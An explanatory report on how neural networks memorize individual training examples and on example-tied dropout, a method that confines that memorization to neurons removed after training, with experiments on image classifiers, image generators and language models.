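# Example-tied dropout: confining a neural network's memorization to removable neurons

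## What it means for a network to memorize an example

Example-tied dropout trains a neural network so that what the network memorizes about single training examples collects in neurons that can later be removed. Each training example gets its own fixed set of extra neurons, which are active only when that example comes up in training, and the finished model runs without any of them. Maini, Mozer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google proposed the method in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) and tried it on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Memorization affects privacy because attackers can extract training data from some models, and it affects accuracy because a network will memorize wrong labels along with right ones.

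### The leave-one-out test

High accuracy on the training data is no proof of memorization. A network trained on thousands of horse pictures will usually recognize one more horse, whether or not that picture was among them. An example counts as memorized when the correct prediction depends on the example's own presence in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a definition. For a training procedure $A$ and a dataset $S$ whose $i$-th example is a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the memorization score is

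$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that a model $h$ trained on the whole dataset predicts the label. The second is the same probability for a model trained on the dataset without that example. These are probabilities because training is partly random (for instance, the weights start from random values), so two runs on the same data produce different models. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

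In a made-up example, a researcher trains 100 networks on a dataset that includes a photograph of an ostrich labeled "bird", and another 100 without that photograph. Of the networks trained with it, 98 classify it as a bird, compared with 21 of those trained without it. The score is 0.98 − 0.21 = 0.77, so the ostrich is memorized. For a photograph of a sparrow, the two counts might be 99 and 97, which gives a score of 0.02. A network trained on the full dataset would probably classify both photographs correctly, so its training accuracy would not show this difference.

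The definition concerns labels, so a network can memorize that a certain picture is a "bird" without being able to reproduce the picture. Feldman shows that the average memorization score equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, which is the difference between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A large gap therefore means that the network has memorized many labels.

Running the test directly is impractical for a dataset of ordinary size, since every example needs its own batch of models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020) say in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, even for fairly rough estimates. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so they could use every model in the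 estimate for every example. This still required 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small color pictures in 100 classes.

### Mislabeled and atypical examples

Maini and colleagues used two substitutes for the test that need less computation. One is the mislabeled example, which an experimenter makes by changing the label of a training picture to a wrong class. If a frog is relabeled "truck", for example, nothing in the other pictures suggests that this frog is a truck. A network trained without it would almost never answer "truck", so the second term of Feldman's formula is close to zero. A network that does give that answer has memorized the label. The experimenter therefore knows which examples require memorization without training a second network. However, mislabeled examples are artificial, and Maini and colleagues call this a very strong notion of memorization.

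Atypical examples, the other stand-in, have correct labels but look so unlike the rest that models trained without them usually get them wrong. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), compares them to irregular verbs. A learner who knows the rule behind "kissed" and "kicked" can form the past tense of a new verb, but must memorize "went". Maini and colleagues found atypical examples using that paper's consistency score, or C-score. A picture's C-score is the share of models that predict its label correctly when trained without it, averaged over training sets of different sizes. For the smaller image collections, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 models at each of several sizes, from 10% to 90% of the available data. A score near 1 means that the other pictures are enough for a model to predict the label.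 Maini and colleagues counted every picture with a C-score below 0.5 as one that the network has to memorize.

This cutoff roughly matches Feldman's. Networks fit nearly all of their training data, so the first term in his formula is close to 1, and an example's memorization score is about one minus the accuracy on it of models trained without it. The match is loose because the C-score also averages over small training sets, on which models do worse. A low C-score also doesn't guarantee that an example is rare but correctly labeled. Among the lowest-ranked pictures, Jiang and colleagues found unusual forms, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle, but also ambiguous pictures and some whose original labels were probably wrong.

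### Why memorizing a rare example can help

If networks memorized only errors, removing what they memorized would cost nothing. Feldman's long-tail argument explains why it may cost something.

In this argument, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and a "long tail" of many others are rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many of the rare ones will appear exactly once, and nothing else in the data may reveal their correct label. If the true frequency of such a subpopulation is around $1/n$, new data will contain it about as often as the training set did, so memorizing its single example lowers the error on new data by on the order of $1/n$. If the example is an oddity that will hardly ever recur, memorizing it gains almost nothing. A single example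 is not enough to tell these cases apart, so a learning procedure can't memorize the useful rare examples without also memorizing the useless ones.

Each gain is tiny, but together they are substantial. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common subpopulation's frequency is proportional to $1/i$). About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. A procedure that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% in a ten-class problem of this sort.

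This argument applies only partly to wrong labels. When a mislabeled picture belongs to a common subpopulation, the network can learn the right answer from the many correctly labeled pictures like it, so memorizing the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. Most label errors are of this kind when they are scattered at random over a dataset of mostly ordinary pictures. Removing memorized content should therefore improve accuracy on new pictures when that content is random label noise, and reduce it when the content is rare, correct examples.

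Experiments support this reasonably well. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorized training picture strongly affected the prediction on a particular test picture. The pairs covered 888 test pictures, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test pictures, where accuracy dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%. Some of this is an artifact, because CIFAR-100 contains near-duplicates and the strongest pairs are mostly near-duplicates. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in most of those pairs the two pictures looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

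Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, suppressed memorization directly. They gave every training picture an extra random label, added an output to the network to predict that label, and penalized the network whenever the prediction was correct. On the full ImageNet collection, nearly 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy. It brought no gain on small subsets of ImageNet, and on a version of ImageNet with some deliberately scarce classes, the network could no longer predict the scarce ones. With label noise added, the penalty helped considerably. The value of memorizing therefore seems to depend on how sparsely the training data cover the task. This is consistent with *Trade-offs in Data Memorization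 via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, in which Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved for several simple classification problems that an accurate learner needs to memorize less information about its training data as the number of examples grows.

### Layers, neurons, dropout and the 2023 setup

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using adjustable weights, and a neuron is the unit in a layer that produces a single output. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of values called a channel. Maini and colleagues treat each channel as a single neuron, and this report does the same. An epoch is one pass through the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and Maini and colleagues saved one after every epoch.

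Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced ordinary dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Each time a training example comes up, dropout makes a new random draw that leaves out each neuron in the inner layers with probability one half. The finished network uses all of its neurons, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. Dropout is meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron becomes useful only in combination with particular other neurons. Example-tied dropout also leaves neurons out during training, but it replaces the random draw with a fixed assignment of neurons to examples.

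Maini and colleagues ran their experiments on three standard image datasets with ten classes each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small color training pictures of animals and vehicles, MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits, and SVHN has digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They trained two convolutional networks, the small ResNet-9 and the much deeper ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them with the architecture that most language models use. Unless they state otherwise, they first changed 10% of the training labels to a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes 5,000 mislabeled examples in CIFAR-10. They left the labels unchanged for the experiments on atypical examples. They trained for 50 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on a small batch of examples, here 512 at a time.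 The experiments are modest in scale, with few classes and many examples of each, and the long-tail argument gives reason to expect that removing memorization would hurt performance more on data with many classes that have few examples each.

### The belief that late layers memorize

When Maini and colleagues began their work, the common view was that a network's early layers learn general features and its last few layers memorize the exceptions. Most of the support for this view came from two 2021 papers.

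Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how early in a network a picture's classification is settled. At each layer, they compared the picture's activations, the numbers that the layer's neurons produce, with those of the training pictures, and found the most common class among the 30 nearest. The picture's "prediction depth" is the earliest layer for which this class matches the network's final answer at that layer and every later one. Prediction depth was small for typical pictures and large for mislabeled or visually confusing ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomized, mislabeled pictures had activations close to those of their true class in the earlier layers and close to those of their assigned class in later ones. Baldock and colleagues said this fit the view that "early layers generalize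 while later layers memorize".

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached the same view using geometry. They shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, until it fitted them. At each layer, they treated each class's activations as a cloud of points and estimated how easily flat boundaries could separate the clouds. In early layers, the relabeled pictures still grouped by their true classes. Grouping by the shuffled labels appeared abruptly in the last layers. They then reset the fully trained network's final convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch. With that change alone, the network was more than 90% as accurate as the best version saved before it began to memorize.

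This rewinding experiment is stronger evidence than the measurements because it shows how changing the network affects its predictions. It does not rule out a contribution from other layers, since a prediction that passes through sixteen layers can fail when any one of them changes. The measurements show only where a memorized label becomes visible in the activations, and earlier layers may do much of the computation that makes it visible.

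Feldman and Zhang had already found some evidence against the narrowest version of the belief, that the last layer does the memorizing. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer 4,000 times on random subsets. If that version were true, leaving an example out should have made the network's prediction for it worse. Only 38 examples had memorization scores above 0.25 by this procedure, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization had therefore happened in earlier layers, though perhaps in ones close to the last.

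Newer work has reproduced the late-layer pattern but weakened the belief that memorization sits in the late layers. Becker and colleagues attached their random-label outputs after each of the 12 blocks of a vision transformer and found almost no memorization after the first block and a great deal in the later ones. When they penalized memorization at the last block only, it fell there and rose in blocks 2 to 6. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 pictures of random noise with arbitrary labels to CIFAR-10, then removed the combinations of weights that mattered least to the network's outputs, one layer at a time. In the first layer, this lowered accuracy on the noise pictures to about 30% and barely changed accuracy on real ones. In the last layer, they found no setting that lowered accuracy on the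 noise pictures while preserving it on real ones. Maini and colleagues had tested the belief directly in 2023 by tracking and altering individual layers, and concluded that memorization is spread across the network.

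## Which layers and neurons a memorized example depends on

### Gradient accounting

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. If most memorization happened in one layer, mislabeled examples should produce unusually large gradients there. Maini and colleagues looked for such a layer with a method they call gradient accounting. In every epoch, they computed separate gradients for the clean and mislabeled examples and compared their sizes (norms) in each layer.

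In every layer of ResNet-9, the 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures with wrong labels contributed about as much gradient as the other 90%, so a mislabeled picture contributed roughly nine times as much as a clean one on average. The pattern was similar in the larger ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, on all three datasets, and with 5% or 20% of the labels wrong. Mislabeled pictures may contribute more because the network has to fit each wrong label separately, whereas clean examples push the weights in similar directions, so fitting one helps the network fit others.

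The gradients from the clean and mislabeled examples also pointed in largely opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30. A step that helped the network fit the wrong labels therefore tended to make it worse on the clean examples.

These two results are related. The weights move according to the sum of the two gradients, which was much smaller than either gradient. Two large gradients can have a small sum only if they are about equal in size and nearly opposite in direction. The similar sizes therefore reflect a balance between the two groups of examples in each layer, and are weak evidence of where the network ends up storing the wrong labels.

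There is also direct evidence that gradients are a poor guide to where memorization occurs. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned language models so that only two chosen layers could learn the wrong labels, then tested whether various methods could find those layers. A related gradient measure ranked one of the two layers highest only slightly more than 60% of the time, while methods that replaced or retrained layers were almost always right.

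### Layer rewinding

Rewinding tests what a layer contributes to a fully trained network. Maini and colleagues returned one layer's weights to an earlier checkpoint, left the other layers unchanged and measured accuracy on the training set. During training, accuracy on the mislabeled examples had stayed below 20% until epoch 30. Yet rewinding a late layer to a checkpoint from before epoch 30 barely reduced accuracy on those examples.

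The layers that mattered for memorized examples differed between networks. In ResNet-50, where the experiment rewound whole blocks of layers, the third block mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. Most of the layers that were critical for mislabeled examples were also critical for clean ones.

Stephenson and colleagues had found the opposite when they rewound the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Both results may be right, since the critical layers vary with the architecture and the dataset. Maini and colleagues also acknowledge that rewinding is an imperfect test because layers learn at different speeds. If a layer had almost reached its final weights by epoch 10, rewinding it to epoch 10 will have little effect, whatever the layer contributes.

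### Layer retraining

To avoid this problem, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the rest of the network, and trained that layer for up to 20 epochs on clean examples only, so it was never trained on a wrong label. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network still went back to giving nearly all of the mislabeled examples their wrong labels.

If the wrong labels come back after a layer is reset and retrained on only clean examples, the frozen layers must have held the information about those labels, and the reset layer was redundant for memorization. Wrong labels that don't come back don't prove that the reset layer held something essential, because retraining may have found different weights that suit the clean examples but no longer work with what the frozen layers hold. On MNIST, retraining layer 5 brought accuracy on the mislabeled examples above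 70% at one point, but it ended below 10%. The temporary recovery shows that the other layers still held most of the wrong labels.

Retraining any layer except 4 or 5 could bring accuracy on the mislabeled examples to 100%, so Maini and colleagues describe those two layers as more important for memorization. The test makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Another limit is that the test changes one layer at a time. If two layers could each produce a wrong label without the other, changing either one alone would make it look redundant. Dankers and Titov addressed this by changing several adjacent layers at once. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models on 12 text-classification tasks in which 15% of the labels were wrong. They then retrained layers on clean data, or swapped in layers from a model that had learned only the original labels. For most combinations of model and task,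 changing one layer caused less than 15% of the forgetting that changing all 12 did. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to change 7 to 10 layers to undo the memorization completely.

Early layers mattered more overall, but later layers were more involved on tasks where the model generalized better. Dankers and Titov followed the mislabeled texts through the network and saw the activations shift gradually from the true class toward the assigned one. This would explain why Baldock and colleagues saw wrong labels emerge only in late layers, since a shift that begins early can take many layers to change the predicted class.

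Maini and colleagues repeated the three tests on atypical examples (C-score below 0.5). The gradient and rewinding results were similar to those for wrong labels. In the retraining test, every layer could learn from typical examples alone and still reach 100% accuracy on the atypical ones at some point, with no exceptions like layers 4 and 5. The memorization of atypical examples therefore seems even more dispersed than that of wrong labels.

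### Removing neurons one at a time

Since no layer held the memorized labels on its own, Maini and colleagues turned to single neurons. For a given training example, they searched for the neuron that mattered most to its prediction, set that neuron's output to zero, and repeated the search until the prediction changed. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best neuron at each step without planning ahead. At each step it picks the neuron $j$ in layer $l$ that maximizes

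$$\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\left(\ell(\overline{F}(x_i),y_i)-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}(S,\overline{F})\right)\right]_j.$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on the chosen example, $\mathcal{L}$ is the total error on the $n$ training examples, and $\theta_l$ denotes the weights of layer $l$. The gradient is a quick estimate of each neuron's effect. The second term steers the search away from neurons whose removal would worsen predictions in general, and a random batch of training examples replaces the whole set.

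Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes chosen to fool a network. A search guided by gradients could exploit the same fragility and flip a prediction without finding the important neurons. The network $\overline{F}$ in the formula therefore averages its output over five copies of the picture, each with different random noise added. The final count for each example is an average over more than 30 training runs.

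In tests of a ResNet-9 on 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, flipping the prediction for a mislabeled example required removing 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabeled examples needed fewer than 10. Accuracy on the other training examples was also about 10% higher after flipping a mislabeled example than after flipping a clean one, though some of this difference must come from removing a third as many neurons. For both kinds of example, the removed neurons were spread over several layers in similar proportions.

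The count can also help find label errors. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example needs fewer removals than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.89 (0.5 would be guessing). An older method that uses how late in training the network learns an example scored 0.87, and another that uses how quickly the network forgets an example once training continues without it scored 0.93.

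### Breaking a prediction and storing a memory

The experiment shows that removing a few neurons is enough to change the prediction on a memorized example. Maini and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that memorization is confined to a few neurons dispersed over the layers. Mislabeled examples may simply be easier to flip, given how classifiers work, but nobody has established that this explains the 5.1 neurons.

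When a network memorizes a frog labeled "truck", the score for "truck" has to exceed a "frog" score that is still high, because the network has learned from thousands of other frogs. The memorized label can therefore be much easier to overturn than an ordinary frog's label, even if both depend on the same number of neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mislabeled frog scores 8 for "frog" and 10 for "truck", with 40 neurons each adding 0.25 to the "truck" score. Removing nine of these neurons lowers "truck" to 7.75, and the answer becomes "frog". If an ordinary frog scores 10 for "frog", built up in the same way, and 1 for "truck", the search would have to remove 37 neurons to change the answer.

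Two findings fit this account. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, measured how far a training picture's pixels have to change before the network's answer changes. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, this distance was much shorter for mislabeled pictures than for clean ones. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and removed neurons in random order. The five networks that generalized worst lost accuracy faster than the five that generalized best. They did this without searching for memory neurons, so fragility alone can produce this kind of difference, at least between whole networks.

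A closer parallel is an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. For one picture at a time, they removed the combinations of weights to which its prediction was most sensitive. Mislabeled pictures changed class more readily than clean ones, and after the removal the network gave them their true label more often than the wrong one. Removing nine such combinations barely affected other pictures, lowering test accuracy from 73.4% to 72.3%. The return to the true label is expected from the frog example, but it would also happen if the removal had erased the memory completely. The small effect on other pictures supports Maini and colleagues, since it suggests that each memory depends on weights that matter little elsewhere.

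A better test is whether the neurons that the search finds are enough for unlearning. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) tried to make a ResNet-18 forget a tenth of its CIFAR-10 training pictures, drawn from two classes. They used an adapted version of the greedy search to find neurons for each of these pictures, then reset all of those neurons and retrained them on the remaining data. Some of the pictures' influence remained, since accuracy on them was 13 percentage points higher than in a network trained from scratch without them. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer left a gap of 19 points.

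The search therefore finds neurons that matter more than random ones, but too few to account for what the network learned from the pictures. A method that selected more neurons, covering up to 30% of the network's parameters, came within half a point of the target. This experiment used ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the result may not hold exactly for wrong labels, whose influence could be more concentrated.

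Work on language models gives a more general reason for caution. Hase and colleagues point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit at one place doesn't show whether the same change was possible elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example involving attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer layer that control which pieces of the input influence each other. The best possible edits at the heads found to be most closely linked to truthful answers worked no better than the best possible edits at random heads.

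### Hidden copies in image generators

Experiments on image generators most clearly separate the parts of a network that store a memorized example from the parts whose removal stops the network reproducing it. In these models, memorizing means reproducing a training picture almost exactly. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates pictures from captions, using 500 captions known to trigger copies. It tested two existing methods that look for the neurons or weights responsible and delete them. The model could reproduce 98% of the tested memorized pictures before deletion, 20% after one method and none after the other.

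They then searched for inputs other than captions that would bring the memorized picture back. The generator receives a caption as a list of numbers, and they adjusted these numbers in 50 small steps. The rates rose to 99% and 72%. The same search hardly ever produced a copy of a picture that the model had not memorized, so the search was not supplying the picture. Deletion had stopped the caption from producing the picture but had not removed the picture from the model.

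Kowalczuk and colleagues argue from this that memorization is not local. Even starting from random numbers, they found 100 different inputs that produced the same memorized picture. The network's activations differed about as much across these inputs as across captions of different pictures, and the deletion methods selected different weights for different inputs. Deleting ten times as many weights with the second method removed the copies but badly damaged the model's other pictures. Fine-tuning all the weights against many such inputs reduced the rate to 2% without loss of image quality.

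Lian, Cai and colleagues (November 2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They compared each attention head's behavior with and without the caption. For memorized pictures, a few heads in the early layers responded far more strongly to the caption than the rest. Suppressing the three most responsive heads in a layer made the output much less like the training picture. Suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect, and suppressing the three least responsive had almost none.

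This well-controlled comparison shows that a few heads play an unusually large role in turning a caption into a copy. The picture could still be stored across many weights and usually retrieved through those heads. Evidence that the heads store the picture would require showing that suppressing them also stops copying from the inputs that Kowalczuk and colleagues found by search.

### Weight directions and lower layers

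Memorization may also look scattered because neurons are the wrong unit for measuring it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides a layer's weights into directions, each of which is a pattern of small changes across many weights. It ranks the directions by curvature, which is how sharply the error rises when the weights move that way. Averaged over the data, curvature is high for directions that many examples rely on and close to zero for directions that matter to only one example, so deleting the low-curvature directions should remove mostly memorized content.

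In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of its labels wrong, editing only the first and last of the 12 blocks cut the share of mislabeled pictures given their wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The edited network gave 66.5% of them their true label, up from 10.5%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a similar edit to three layers reduced word-for-word recitation of one set of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also lowered arithmetic scores to between 66% and 74% of their original level, so the flat directions hold more than recited text.

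In ResNet-20 experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, keeping only the directions that mattered most for clean pictures separated wrong labels from real ones, both in the first layer and in a convolutional layer near the end. The result depended on how they chose the directions. When they used all the training data, including the wrong labels, the separation in the late layer was weaker. They describe memorization as "both diffuse and localizable", which fairly describes the vision results as a whole.

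Language models that recite their training text seem to depend more on early layers to do so. *Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traced how training on a passage changed the parameters of Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. The influence of memorized passages was spread across the network but peaked in the early layers. Setting well under 0.1% of the parameters to zero stopped the models from reciting the sampled passages and hardly affected other text. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling one attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

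These interventions are open to the same doubt as the neuron search, and Eichin and colleagues say their effects on the models' robustness and other predictions are unclear. They also found that the input embeddings, which turn words into numbers, received a large part of the memorization updates, but deleting parameters there damaged the model's general performance as quickly as it removed the recited text. Gradient accounting can therefore assign a large share of the updates to a part of the network where memorized text can't be removed selectively.

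Some work on language models points to higher layers rather than early ones. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that other researchers reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers, and attributes the conflict with early-layer findings to different forms of memorization. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found important neurons in higher layers when language models memorized wrong answers to addition problems. Most of these neurons behaved much as they had before the memorization. For example, one still responded to sums in certain ranges, but its response was much weaker on the memorized problem. In this case the network had stored the wrong answer by adjusting neurons it also used for ordinary addition, so deleting them would remove some of its ability to add.

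## How example-tied dropout works and what it removes from image classifiers

Example-tied dropout chooses the neurons that will hold memorized content before training starts, so there is no need to search the trained network for that content. The idea came from Maini and colleagues' neuron-removal experiment, which suggested that a small set of neurons might be enough to hold the exceptions.

### The algorithm

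Example-tied dropout makes a fraction $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons in each layer generalization neurons, which stay on for every example. The rest are memorization neurons. Before training, the algorithm randomly assigns some of these to each training example, and $p_{\text{mem}}$ sets how many. The assigned neurons form the example's mask, which stays the same in every epoch.

Maini and colleagues put a masking step after each layer of a ResNet-9. When example $i$ comes up in training, this step multiplies the output $z_l$ of layer $l$ by a list of ones and zeros:

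$$\tilde{z}_l = m_l^{(i)} \odot z_l.$$

An entry of $m_l^{(i)}$ is 1 if the neuron is a generalization neuron or one of the memorization neurons assigned to example $i$, and 0 otherwise. A neuron multiplied by zero has no effect on the error for this example, so the example doesn't change that neuron's weights. Each example therefore trains all of the generalization neurons but only its own memorization neurons. After training, the masking step sets every memorization neuron to zero for all pictures, including new ones, which have no memorization neurons assigned to them.

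The procedure doesn't identify which examples need memorizing. An ordinary image of a horse gets a mask of the same size as an image of a frog labeled "truck", so the separation between memorization and generalization has to arise during training. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain it by how many examples share each neuron. Every example uses the generalization neurons, so training on thousands of correctly labeled frogs tends to reverse any changes the mislabeled frog causes there. Fewer examples use the mislabeled frog's memorization neurons, so the network can store the wrong label there more easily.

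The 2023 description of $p_{\text{mem}}$ is ambiguous. Maini and colleagues assign each example its neurons "from the remaining fraction", so $p_{\text{mem}}$ could be a share of the whole layer or only of the memorization neurons. Later users of the method adopt the second reading. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) define it that way explicitly in *FairDropout*, and Schoepf and colleagues switch on 20% of the memorization neurons for each example.

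### One layer in numbers

Suppose a layer has 100 channels, with $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{mem}} = 0.2$. Forty channels are on for every picture. The other 60 are memorization channels, and each picture is assigned 12 of them. Each picture therefore uses 52 channels in training, but the finished network uses only the 40 that are always on. Two pictures share 12 × 12 / 60 = 2.4 memorization channels on average. With 50,000 training pictures, each memorization channel is on for about 10,000 of them.

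Thousands of pictures therefore train each channel, although Maini and colleagues describe memorization neurons on their project page as firing only for their own example. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 12 channels from 60, so it is unlikely that any two of the 50,000 pictures have the same mask, even in this one layer. The memory of the mislabeled frog lies in the joint effect of its 12 channels.

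This limits the method's use for unlearning. Deleting the frog's 12 channels would affect the other pictures that use at least one of them, which is about 95% of them. Example-tied dropout is suited to removing everything in the memorization neurons at once, but it can't cleanly remove one person's photograph on request and leave the other memorized pictures in place.

### Accuracy before and after the switch-off

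Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows its accuracy with the memorization neurons on and then off. For mislabeled examples, accuracy is how often the network predicts the wrong label it was trained on.

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Mislabeled examples | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
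| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Even a network that had never seen the wrong labels would predict some of them by chance. With its memorization neurons switched off, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 17.3% of test pictures. A randomly chosen wrong label should match about one in nine of these errors, or 1.9% of pictures. The same calculation gives 1.2% for SVHN and 0.1% for MNIST. The observed rates are close to these, so switching off the neurons removes nearly all of the wrong labels' effect on the network's predictions for the mislabeled pictures.

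Example-tied dropout removes less of what the network memorized about clean examples. The CIFAR-10 network is still 8.1 percentage points more accurate on clean training pictures than on new ones, and the SVHN network is 6.2 points more accurate. Such a gap is a sign of memorization, so the generalization neurons must still hold some information specific to individual training pictures.

These tests also measure only predictions. Maini and colleagues did not check for hidden traces of memorization like those in the image generators, for example by briefly retraining the generalization neurons to see whether the network predicted the wrong labels again.

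The network no longer correctly classified about 4,100 of the 45,000 clean CIFAR-10 training pictures. According to Maini and colleagues, most of these pictures were ambiguous, unusual, or wrongly labeled in the original dataset. They give examples but no count. The long-tail argument predicts the errors on the unusual pictures.

The settings control this trade-off. Maini and colleagues tried 12 combinations on CIFAR-10. With $p_{\text{mem}} = 0.2$, raising $p_{\text{gen}}$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased clean training accuracy after the switch-off from 86.9% to 95.0%, but it also increased accuracy on the wrong labels from 2.8% to 6.9%. With $p_{\text{mem}} = 0.1$, the same change increased clean accuracy from 84.2% to 93.0% and accuracy on the wrong labels from 2.9% to 4.9%. A larger set of generalization neurons can store more of the training data, including the wrong labels. Still, accuracy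 on the wrong labels never exceeded 7% in any combination, so the method doesn't require precise tuning.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Maini and colleagues compared the method with ordinary dropout and with a sparse network, both set to match $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.4$. The network with ordinary dropout fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels, and the sparse network fitted 99.8%. Restricting how much of the network is active was therefore not enough to prevent memorization, at least at this level. The comparison covers only training examples, so it doesn't show which network classifies new pictures best.

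Test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7% when the network's memorization neurons were removed. A test picture has no mask assigning it memorization neurons, so any that were on before the removal had learned the peculiarities of other pictures and may well have misled the network. Because both figures come from the same network, they don't show whether an ordinarily trained network would have scored above or below 82.7%.

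Nanfack and Belilovsky make this kind of comparison for a different problem. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a set of around 200,000 celebrity photographs. Only 1% of the training faces are blond men, so a network can do well by treating gender as a clue to hair color. A network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified only 45% of the blond men in the test set. With example-tied dropout after one block of layers and both settings at 0.2, accuracy on the worst-performing group was also about 45% with the memorization neurons on, but about 80% with them off.

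Removing memorization helps blond men even though they are a rare group. They make up 1% of the collection, but that is more than a thousand pictures, so the network can learn what they have in common, unlike the one-off cases of the long-tail argument. Nanfack and Belilovsky suggest that ordinary training leads the network to memorize these men one by one and that the memories do not carry over to new faces. When they used the greedy search to remove the most critical neurons for single blond men from an ordinarily trained network, accuracy on the worst group rose in about 75% of cases. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how the generalization neurons come to rely less on gender.

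### A test with three kinds of corruption

Schoepf and colleagues made a broader comparison with ordinary networks, though it is not fully independent because Michael Mozer worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. They treated example-tied dropout as a way to unlearn corrupted data, meaning training examples with errors or deliberate manipulation. They described each unlearning task by its discovery rate, which is the share of corrupted examples identified by the time unlearning starts, and its regularity, which is how far the corrupted examples share a pattern.

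Researchers corrupted 1,000 training pictures in one of three ways. Random wrong labels have low regularity because the affected pictures have nothing in common. Swapping the labels of two classes, such as cats and dogs, has medium regularity. A poison trigger has high regularity because every corrupted picture carries the same small pattern and the same label. An attacker who plants such a trigger can later add the pattern to any picture to get that label from the classifier.

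"Healed" accuracy, a stricter measure of success than the one from 2023, is the share of corrupted training pictures that the network assigns to their true class. If the network classifies a frog mislabeled "truck" as a "cat", it no longer repeats the wrong label, but the picture does not count as healed. Utility is accuracy on clean test pictures.

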